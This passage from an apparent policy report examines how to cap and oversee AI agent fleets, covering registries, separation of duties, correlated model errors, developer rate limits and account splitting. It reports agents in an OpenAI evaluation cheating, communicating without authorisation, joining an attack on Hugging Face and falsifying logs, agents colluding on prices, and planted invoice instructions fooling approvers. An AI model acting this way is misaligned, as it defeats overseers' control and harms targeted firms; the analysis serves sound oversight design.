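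The registry would therefore be a list of approved firms. Each agent would have to keep a real-time record of its actions for its user, but nobody would have to combine the records. The draft does allow a platform to set usage limits for a provider, which could cap the total activity of that provider's agents on the platform. The limits would have to be in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk for the platform, so a platform could not easily justify one by citing harm elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that bypass the official interface by controlling a user's browser and acting as the user.

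Private certifiers could check providers on the FTC's behalf, and certification would create a presumption that the provider complies. No certifier would be allowed to get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, though all of its revenue could still come from the firms it certifies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how certification went wrong with TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies. TRUSTe often carried out no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

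The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, comes closer to a registry of running agents. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on September 9, 2026. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, including agents brought in by employees or outside vendors. The standards would also cover verifying who built and operates each agent. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, while federal contractors would face pressure to meet them.

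An inventory of this kind would include agents running on any developer's models, but only within one organisation. Each organisation would have its own inventory, and the announcement mentions no duty to combine them. A developer could not use them to count the running copies of its model.

Elsewhere, the main registration duties apply to products and services. China requires providers of recommendation and generative AI services that could influence public opinion to file their algorithms with the internet regulator, and the filing does not depend on how many copies are running. The EU's AI Act will require providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but that duty does not apply yet, and it also covers systems rather than individual instances. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of the largest models, and Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary guidance.

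### Surveillance and control of users

Agents increasingly do things their users would otherwise do themselves, so a record of what agents do is close to a record of their users' lives. Chan, Ezell and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposals. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few companies, and that governments or those companies could abuse this access.

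Even the five basic fields can reveal sensitive information. An entry showing that a civil servant's agent started at 2 a.m. with permission to write to a newspaper would expose a whistleblower without including any of the message. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists whistleblowing, personal safety and the expression of new ideas among what losing anonymity could harm.

The registry could also become a means of control. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare an agent's long-lasting ID to the cookies that track people across websites. Advertisers or political campaigns could learn a user's preferences from the agent's activity and then try to influence the agent. Governments could impose rules on particular agents, and services could rank users and unfairly refuse some. If agents become necessary for ordinary business, whoever can refuse to register an agent will have considerable power over its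 user.

The usual reply is that an agent's identity can be traceable without being public, like a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only the registration authority can connect to the driver. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the owner's name and release it only when needed, as internet providers do when they identify a customer in a criminal investigation. An agent could also prove a single fact, for example that a real person is responsible for it, without revealing anything else.

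Chan, Ezell and colleagues would restrict access to more detailed records. A regulator might normally see only totals, or records with the names removed, and would have to show a compelling need before learning who a particular user is. Drake would have separate services, rather than the identity registry, keep records of behaviour. The draft also assigns identity numbers at random so that outsiders cannot work out how many agents have registered. A regulator enforcing a cap would need to get the total from the registry itself.

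These designs suit a cap fairly well, because tracking a budget takes little personal information. The intermediary could verify each owner once and issue one account number. The ledger would record, for example, that account 4817 had used $15,600 of its budget, but not the owner's name or what the money bought. The ledger could refuse any charge that would exceed the budget, so nobody would need the power to cancel an identity.

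Some risk remains, since times and amounts can be enough to identify a person, and the intermediary's list of names would attract hackers and governments. Deleting the detailed entries when the budget period ends would reduce the damage from a leak. But investigators want the entries kept, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that some harms appear so late that logs may be needed long after the agent has stopped running. A registry that supported investigations as well as the cap would have to keep far more data than the cap alone requires.

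As a compromise, a registry of agents could leave small users anonymous and identify only owners with large budgets. The US regulator of derivatives markets similarly collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a threshold, so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. The anonymous accounts in an agent registry would need very small budgets, because the registry could not detect that one party had opened a thousand of them.

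## Separation of duties among copies of one model

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive task. It can block dangerous combinations of permissions, which a budget cannot, but only if the parties are independent. Even if a registry proves that different agents requested and approved a payment, the approver may share the fault that produced a bad request if both agents run on the same model.

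Under separation of duties, one party might request a $30,000 payment to a supplier, a second might check it against the order and the delivery note before approving it, and a third might later reconcile the company's books with its bank statement. A dishonest requester can invent a supplier but cannot pay it, and a dishonest approver can pay only what someone else has requested. If those two conspire, the third party can still notice that the company paid for goods that never arrived.

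### Where the rule comes from

Separation of duties is centuries older than computers, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out a version for computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They observed that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open it. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

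*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (David Clark and David Wilson, 1987) applied separation of duties to business fraud. It divided a purchase into authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If a different person does each step, the company's records should match what happened in the warehouse and at the bank, unless those people conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people at random, so that someone planning fraud cannot count on a willing partner.

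Choosing an approver at random helps much less with copies of a model than with employees, because a company that picks from 400 instances gets the same weights every time. Employees also risk dismissal and prison if they approve a colleague's fake invoice, and an agent has no comparable reason to refuse.

### Fixed roles and changing roles

Many companies manage permissions through role-based access control, which attaches permissions to roles such as "approver" and assigns those roles to people. Static separation of duties forbids anyone to hold both the requester and the approver role. Dynamic separation of duties lets a person hold both but not use both in the same session, an arrangement that suits a small office where anyone may have to cover for an absent colleague.

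The dynamic form has a gap, since a person can request a payment, log out, and log in again as an approver. To close it, the payment system must record who requested each payment and reject that person's approval. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents AI agents may rely on, similarly bars whoever wrote a version of a document from approving it, even if they are a reviewer. The server enforces the rule, so nobody can get around it by altering the program on their own computer. The rule applies only in "governed" mode, and otherwise one author can write and publish in a single step.

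The static, dynamic and history-based rules all compare identities. If the purchasing company gives each copy of model M its own identity, one copy can request a payment and another can approve it, because the rules would count them as two parties.

### Checking the rule across a fleet

Ninghui Li, Mahesh Tripunitara and Ziad Bizri studied a more general rule in a 2007 paper, *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty*. Under this rule, no group of fewer than *k* people may together hold all *n* permissions that a sensitive task needs. A computer can check the rule for *k* = 2 by looking at each person in turn, but for larger values it may have to look at groups. If a task must take at least six agents (*k* = 6), a fleet of 400 contains about 83 billion groups of five that might break the rule.

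Li and colleagues proved that checking a separation-of-duties rule is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A common substitute is a list of roles that no single user may hold together. A computer can check that list quickly, but checking whether the list guarantees the original rule is also computationally hard in general.

The difficulty shouldn't affect the purchasing company, because a payment involves only three permissions and the check is fast when *n* is small. It matters more for long workflows with dozens of permissions. Counting every copy of a model as one party would make the check easier even for those workflows. A fleet of 400 agents that runs on three models would have three parties, and a computer could check every group of them instantly. But a fleet that runs on a single model would fail any rule with *k* of two or more if its agents together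 hold all the permissions.

### What a second approver adds

Suppose each approver wrongly passes a bad payment 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both pass it 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 bad payments. If the errors have correlation ρ and each approver has error rate *p*, the chance that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two independent approvers would both err. The second is the added chance that both err because they tend to make mistakes on the same payments. At ρ = 1 the sum is *p*, so the second approver adds no protection.

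| Correlation ρ | Chance that both pass a bad payment | Number that get through, per 100,000 bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 50 times as many bad payments get through as when their errors are independent. The second approver still catches 99% of all bad payments, but only about half of those the first one missed, which are the only ones the company needs it to catch.

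More copies may not help. Suppose the approvers respond identically to half of the payments, because of a shared blind spot, and independently to the rest. Their correlation is then 0.5, and *m* approvers all pass a bad payment with probability

0.5p + 0.5pᵐ

The first term does not depend on *m*, so adding approvers cannot reduce the share of bad payments that get through below 0.5%. Two approvers let through 0.505%, and three let through just over 0.500%.

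### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), copies of small models estimated quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Each copy's deviation from its model's average answer was almost uncorrelated with the other copies' deviations. But all copies of a model shared the error in that average, so asking more copies could not remove it. A second copy can therefore catch a random slip, such as a misread digit, but probably not a misunderstanding that comes from training.

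The random part can be large. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that when a model was told to seek approval before dangerous operations, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. An agent this inconsistent is poorly suited to deciding when it needs approval, but a second copy will sometimes object where the first did not.

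Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Pairs from the same developer agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on that set and 7 on another. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they were from different developers.

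In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

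If that correlation held for payment approvers with a 1% error rate, two of them would let through about 0.4% of bad payments, but it may not hold. Kohli's judges were wrong about 30% of the time, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Whether an invoice is fake has a definite answer, and a good approver's rare mistakes may overlap more or less than frequent mistakes on contested questions.

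Other studies have found similar overlap on different tasks:

- **Preferences between answers.** In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.
- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from separate research, so the two are not strictly comparable.
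- **Grading against a list of criteria.** *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper kind of automated judge, and language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

The evidence is less clear on how much worse copies are than different models. In the betting experiment by Begin and colleagues described earlier, errors had a correlation of 0.70 between copies of one small model and 0.40 between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. None of these studies tested agents approving payments, so a company would have to measure the correlation for itself. A thousand known-bad test payments might be enough. Two approvers that each miss 1% of bad payments would each miss about ten. If their errors were independent, there would probably be no payment that both missed,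 but at a correlation of 0.5 there would be about five.

### Shared triggers

Two approvers can also fail together because they read the same text. An attacker who plants an instruction in an invoice reaches every agent that opens it, including the approver. In the benchmark runs that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed, an average of 84% of the agents that met a planted instruction took the same external action. The figure was 48% for the least effective of the 35 instructions they measured.

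A rare trigger of this strength can produce a high correlation between approvers' errors by itself. Suppose that 1% of bad payments contain a planted instruction that causes each approver to miss them 84% of the time, and that each approver misses only 0.16% of the others. Each approver's overall error rate is still about 1%, though a test without planted instructions would show only 0.16%. But 0.71% of bad payments get past both approvers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, even though their errors are independent apart from the effect of the planted instruction.

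An attacker with access to the model can try different invoices on their own copy until one gets through. That invoice will probably also get past other copies with similar instructions. The error rate for invoices chosen this way is therefore likely to be higher than the 1% for ordinary bad payments.

### When copies act together

Separation of duties also assumes that the parties do not conspire. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a market in which three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Preventing a requester from messaging an approver may therefore not be enough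 to prevent collusion if each can see what the other does.

The agents did not cooperate in every setting. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. They lost much of their reward this way, although they could talk to one another. The agents given conflicting programming instructions, described in an earlier section, sabotaged one another, and some disguised their programs as another agent's work. An approver whose task is to find bad payments might therefore refuse a request from a copy of itself, if it recognises the payment as bad.

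Another Anthropic experiment bears on whether a copy would speak up. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that showed the right one were spread among individual agents. On most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5, the most capable model, chose correctly about 85% of the time.

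Splitting the work of processing a payment among three agents also splits the relevant facts. The requester may know that the supplier is new, the approver may know that the order was unusually large, and the reconciler may know that the bank account has changed. Each fact alone may look harmless. If the agents defer to an apparent consensus, separating their duties could make fraud harder to catch.

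Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and given them to separate Claude agents. Anderson cites the case as evidence that safeguards on individual agents can fail to constrain the agents as a group. An approver therefore needs to see the whole transaction, even though the requester should be able to carry out only part of it.

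### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Investigators from the evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an internal service that all of them could reach (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In less than a week, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

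Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers, and they carried out the attack mainly to learn how it worked, more than to steal answers. The scorer made no such check. Agents that already had their answers could have submitted them, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the attack did not raise their scores.

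About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack spread, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others.

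OpenAI names four causes: cheating to gain reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The exchange resembled a request and an approval, but both agents belonged to the same group and had the same goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites an industry analysis that warns of this weakness: separation of duties breaks down because agents can route approvals through one another.

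The 90% figure overstates how alike the agents were. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board attracted those most likely to join in. The 1,200 were a small share of all the agents in the evaluation. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do.

The incident still shows why isolating each agent is not enough. OpenAI had put a boundary around every agent, but the agents shared a service outside it. A company that wants to keep a requester apart from an approver has to look for everything that one can write to and the other can read, which might include a supplier's record or the comment box on an invoice. It must also prevent the agents from altering its records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that agents had falsified,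 apparently all as small tests. A reconciler that relied on such a log could approve a false record, so it should work from the bank's own statement.

The investigators also had trouble separating duties. They had well over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, although that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

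### What would make the approver more independent

A company could replace the second copy with a different model, perhaps from another developer, or with a person. These approvers may have different error rates as well as different correlations with the first. For error rates *p* and *q*, the chance that both err is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table applies this to a first approver with a 1% error rate. The correlations of 0.70 and 0.40 come from the betting experiment with small models, and the other figures are assumptions.

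| Second approver | Error rate | Correlation with the first | Bad payments that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | 1% | 0.70 | 0.70% |
| An equally good different model | 1% | 0.40 | 0.41% |
| A weaker different model | 5% | 0.40 | 0.92% |
| A person who checks the documents | 3% | 0.10 | 0.20% |
| A person who reads the first approver's summary | 3% | 0.50 | 0.88% |

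**Using a different model from the same developer** is the cheapest change, since the company can keep its existing contract. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that already works somewhat like this, where a separate agent running on a dedicated review model approves actions in place of the user. The benefit is uncertain because a developer's models may share training data and methods. In the Hugging Face incident, agents running on two of OpenAI's models joined the same attack.

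**A model from another developer** should have less in common with the model it checks. Anderson recommends that any model monitoring agents come from a different family, though this practice is still unusual. The company would have to pay for a second service and show its invoices and supplier records to a second AI developer. It might also have to accept a weaker model, and the table suggests that a weaker approver can be worse than another copy of a good one unless it actually makes different errors.

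Two approvers also block more good payments when their errors are more independent, because a payment needs both to agree. If each wrongly refuses 2% of good payments, together they block 4% when their errors are independent, compared with 3% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A company with 10,000 payments a day would have to recheck about 100 more good payments each day.

**Human approvers** are the most likely to notice something that every model misses, but their time is expensive. If each check takes three minutes, checking 10,000 payments a day takes 500 hours, or more than 60 full-time employees. Checking only the largest 1% would take five hours, but an agent could then avoid review by splitting a large payment into small ones, unless a ledger tracks the total. Approvers who rush or rely on a model's summary lose much of their independence. *L3M* (2026), a system for running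 agents, requires human approval for only a few steps, including letting agents use a new recipe (a reusable procedure). An agent can grant permissions to agents it starts, but never to itself.

A rule that no model may both request and approve a payment would make the company use one of these alternatives. The payment system would look up the requester's model in the registry and refuse approval from any other copy of it. This rule is easy to enforce, provided the registry links new versions and fine-tuned variants to the original. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two.

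The company can also rely less on the approver's judgement. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of models is likely to accept the same false claim, and checks those approvals against outside evidence. For a payment, ordinary software could compare the invoice with the order, the delivery record and the supplier's known bank account. Such software is not vulnerable to planted instructions, though it cannot judge unusual cases. It also needs records that someone keeps accurate and the requester cannot edit.

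Another option is to restrict what each agent can read and do. In one of *L3M*'s examples, an agent that builds a program cannot run it, and the agent that runs it cannot change it. A company could similarly let one agent read suppliers' emails and pass only an order number, an amount and an account number to a second agent that approves payments. The second agent would never see the text in which an attacker might hide an instruction. This works even if both agents run on the same model, though the second agent would also miss any warning signs in the email. A third agent with no power to request or approve payments could look for those.

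These measures cover only the company's side of the payment. The supplier's invoicing agent may run on the same model as the company's approver, and neither business can tell.

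## Enforcing a cap across one developer's customers

If the supplier and the company both use the developer's own service, the developer can tell that their agents run on the same model, because its servers handle every request to the model. But when an agent pays a supplier or deletes a record, the action usually happens in someone else's systems.

### What the developer can count

| Quantity | Can the developer count it? |
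|---|---|
| Tokens processed on its own servers | Yes |
| Accounts | Yes, but not always who is behind them |
| Calls to tools that the developer hosts | Yes |
| Calls to the customer's own tools | Only the request, not what happened next |
| Payments from the customer's bank account | No |
| Permissions inside the customer's systems | No |
| Use through a cloud company | Depends on who runs the service |

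Hosted tools run on the developer's servers, so the developer can limit their use. Anthropic, for example, has a separate rate limit for its web search tool. It also limits each customer of its hosted agent service to 300 requests a minute for creating agents, sessions and environments. One customer could still make 432,000 of these requests a day, but Anthropic already keeps the counters it would need to cap the total across all customers.

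When a model uses a customer's own tools, it writes a request, such as an instruction to pay a supplier $30,000, and the customer's software carries it out. The developer could read the request and withhold it. But the developer can't easily tell a real payment from a test, and if the payment tool has an uninformative name like "submit", it may not recognise the request as a payment at all. Developers mostly leave this problem to their customers. OpenAI advises customers to be careful about offering bulk processing or automated social media posting, and to set usage limits for their own users.

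Many customers reach a model through a cloud company rather than directly through the developer. According to Amazon's documentation, Anthropic manages the rate limits for Claude Platform on AWS directly, so it could add that use to its own total. Microsoft has its own quotas for the models that agents call on its Foundry service, and customers can ask for more. A cap on everything a model does would require each cloud company to count its customers' use toward the developer's total, or to accept a share of the cap in advance.

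### The limits that developers publish

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls that customers can set. A spend alert sends a notification when monthly spending reaches a chosen amount, but the agents keep working. A hard limit makes further requests fail once spending reaches it. Customers can apply a hard limit to the whole organisation or to one project, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* adds that they can apply one to a single API key, the password that a program uses to reach the model. An organisation can have up to 2,000 projects by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, but a hard limit on the organisation covers all of them together.

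Spending can slightly exceed even the hard limit, because the signal that a customer has reached it takes time to spread through OpenAI's systems. This matters little when the excess is a few dollars' worth of tokens.

OpenAI also assigns each organisation a monthly usage limit, which ranges from $100 for free accounts to $200,000 at the highest standard tier. A customer qualifies for that tier after buying $500 of credit in total.

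Anthropic's monthly caps, described in the first section, work in much the same way. A customer that reaches its cap loses access until the first of the next month unless it gets a higher limit. Anthropic also has a ramp limit, which restricts how fast a customer's token use can grow. Each minute, the customer's use can rise one step above its recent peak. This would slow a fleet that suddenly became busy, as the purchasing fleet did after the price alert. But the limit applies to each organisation separately, so a thousand organisations could go up a step in the same minute.

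A safety cap would have to count text that the developer's servers have recently processed and stored, and treat closely related versions of a model as one. Anthropic's limits on input tokens leave out such text, so a customer whose input is 80% stored text can send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 share rate limits, but Fable 5.2 has its own, so a customer that uses both old and new versions gets two allowances.

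Some limits apply to each agent or conversation and don't restrict the total across them. On Microsoft's Foundry service, an agent can have at most 128 tools and a conversation thread can hold at most 100,000 messages. When a thread is full, Microsoft advises the customer to start another one.

All of these limits apply to one customer or to something smaller. No developer appears to have published a cap on a model's total use across all customers. The closest equivalent is the limit set by hardware. When demand for a model is too high, OpenAI rejects requests with a server-overload error.

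### A limit on data leaving the servers

One narrow cap applies to a model as a whole. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its models' weights. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards Anthropic adopted for its more capable models. The limit is meant to stop anyone from stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model on other computers without its safeguards.

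Rinberg explains that the method works because weights are very large and text is small. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the systems holding them may send out 50 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 days, and customers would notice because they would get no answers. A thief who used only a tenth of it to stay hidden would need 200 days.

This cap on outgoing data avoids most of the problems that a cap on agents' actions would face. All data can be measured in the same unit, and it has to leave through a network that Anthropic can monitor. The cap also works without identifying the sender, whether that is a hacker, an employee or the model itself.

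The cap was still at an early stage in 2025. In its full report, Anthropic called it preliminary and experimental, and expected to need time to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It gave no figure for the limit.

A limit on each site has the same weakness as a limit on each agent. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, argues that Claude's weights go to many data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A thief with access to 20 sites could take a different twentieth of the file from each. At 5 gigabytes a day from each site, the theft would take 10 days instead of 200. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls. The examples in its report include audit logs and multi-factor authentication, but not a limit on outbound data. Enforcing a cap on the total would require someone to add up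 the data leaving every site.

The limit also doesn't restrict what agents do through the model's ordinary answers, because an order for $30,000 of parts, for example, takes up less than a kilobyte.

### How customers get around a limit by splitting accounts

If each account can spend $10,000 a month, a customer who opens 40 accounts can spend $400,000 a month. The Sybil result from the section on registries implies that a developer cannot rule this out without a trusted way to identify who is behind each account.

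Opening more accounts can be cheap. Under OpenAI's published tiers, an account could qualify for a limit of $200,000 a month by buying $500 of credit. If OpenAI didn't notice that the accounts were connected, 40 of them could get a combined limit of $8 million a month by buying $20,000 of credit, which they could still use.

The best evidence of large-scale splitting comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. To get around both restrictions, some Chinese AI companies used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

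In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. It spread requests across Anthropic's service and several cloud platforms, and mixed them with requests from unrelated customers.

Larger campaigns followed. In June, Anthropic sent US senators a letter accusing Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* dates this activity to between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more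 than 151 million exchanges.

The number of exchanges per account was small in every case for which Anthropic gave both figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |
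| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |

Under Anthropic's current rate limits, a customer on the lowest standard tier can send 1,000 requests a minute to the older Opus models that Alibaba was using. Even on the busiest day, the average Alibaba account made fewer requests than that in the whole day. A per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would have stopped many ordinary customers first.

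Banning accounts didn't stop Alibaba either. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

One account can also hide many customers. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated people. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model. A registry that relied on those customers' reports would have recorded the wrong developer.

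These campaigns aimed to copy a model. Nobody has reported account splitting on this scale to give a fleet of agents a larger budget, but the same proxy services would work for that purpose.

A customer can evade a per-customer limit by splitting its work across several accounts, but it can't evade a single total for all accounts this way. If the developer counts every token against one budget, 40 accounts use it up at least as fast as one account doing the same work. The customer with 40 accounts may still get more than a fair share, leaving less for everyone else. The developer therefore needs to identify its customers mainly to divide the total among them.

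### Identity checks, pattern detection and privacy

Anthropic's identity checks vary by customer. It can ask for proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened verification for its student, security researcher and start-up programmes because fraudsters often exploited them.

New organisations may start with lower limits until they have built up a history, which makes each fake account less useful. If a new account could spend only $20 a month, someone would need 20,000 of them to spend $400,000 in a month. However, the largest proxy network that Anthropic described in February had more than 20,000 accounts.

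Checks at sign-up don't help if someone steals a genuine account. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals stole an API key from a business and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Pattern detection looks for accounts that seem to be working together. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts, also suggest that someone is collecting training data, even though a single such request looks harmless. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together. A ledger could use the same evidence to count a group of accounts against one budget.

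Detecting fraudulent accounts at this scale will produce mistakes. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 9,750 honest ones, so about 30% of the flagged accounts would be honest. It would also miss 2,500 fraudulent accounts, which could together spend $25 million a month at $10,000 each. Asking flagged customers for identification would be better than banning them immediately, though some honest customers would still lose time.

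Honest customers can also look coordinated. Thousands of dental practices might use the same booking software, which sends nearly identical requests every morning at nine. The practices have different owners and should have separate budgets, but a detector might group them together.

Detection also requires records that some customers don't want the developer to keep. A hospital or law firm may have a contract that requires the developer to delete its requests and the model's answers immediately. Anthropic reports that researchers linked to foreign governments avoided its controls partly by abusing such contracts. It concludes that it will need to retain some data and check who its users are to offer its most advanced biology capabilities safely.

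An investigation can expose the private information of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic found companies' internal documents and working passwords in the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded. The people who originally sent those requests had not chosen to share anything with Anthropic.

As with a registry, adding up use requires little personal information. The developer needs more when it suspects that several accounts have the same owner. Checking identities carefully before granting a large budget would reduce the need to search through customers' requests later, but it would also make anonymous use harder and burden people who lack the right documents.

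### Two rules from finance

Financial regulators have dealt with both splitting and sudden bursts of automated activity. The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts a trader may hold in some commodities. For corn, the limit is 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels, in the month when contracts come due.

A CFTC rule, 17 CFR 150.4, prevents traders from avoiding the limit by splitting their contracts among several accounts. It adds together the positions in every account that a person controls or owns at least 10% of. If someone owns 10% of three firms that each hold 500 corn contracts, all 1,500 contracts count toward the owner's total, not just 10% of them. That puts the owner 300 over the 1,200-contract limit unless an exemption applies. People who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one trader.

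Firms with a common owner can qualify for an exemption if they trade independently. They must use separately developed trading systems, keep their trades secret from each other and have different people make the decisions. Anyone writing a similar exemption for AI would have to decide whether two firms can be independent if their agents run on the same model.

The CFTC enforces the rule with the large-trader information described in the section on registries. AI developers and cloud companies have no comparable system for reporting to one authority. The CFTC also has a standard unit, because every corn contract covers the same quantity of corn. Tokens don't provide an equivalent unit for AI, since two requests with the same number of tokens can have very different consequences.

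Even with those things in place, a similar rule for AI would prevent one customer from using 40 accounts to get 40 allowances, but it would not create a deployment-wide cap, because the total would still grow with the number of customers.

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) comes closer to a cap on the total. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. The broker must preset a credit or capital limit for each customer and another for itself as a whole. Before an order reaches the exchange, automatic checks must block it if it would exceed a limit. The checks must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. With limited exceptions, the broker, not the customer, must control these checks.

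A failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows why the checks have to be able to stop orders. In August 2012, a faulty software update caused Knight's system to send more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 orders from customers. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the next year, in its first case under the rule.

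The rule relies on three features of stock markets. Exchanges accept orders only through brokers, so every order passes through someone who can check it. Each order specifies a quantity, and usually a price, before it goes through. And the broker may have to cover the loss if a customer can't pay, which gives it a reason to set sensible limits.

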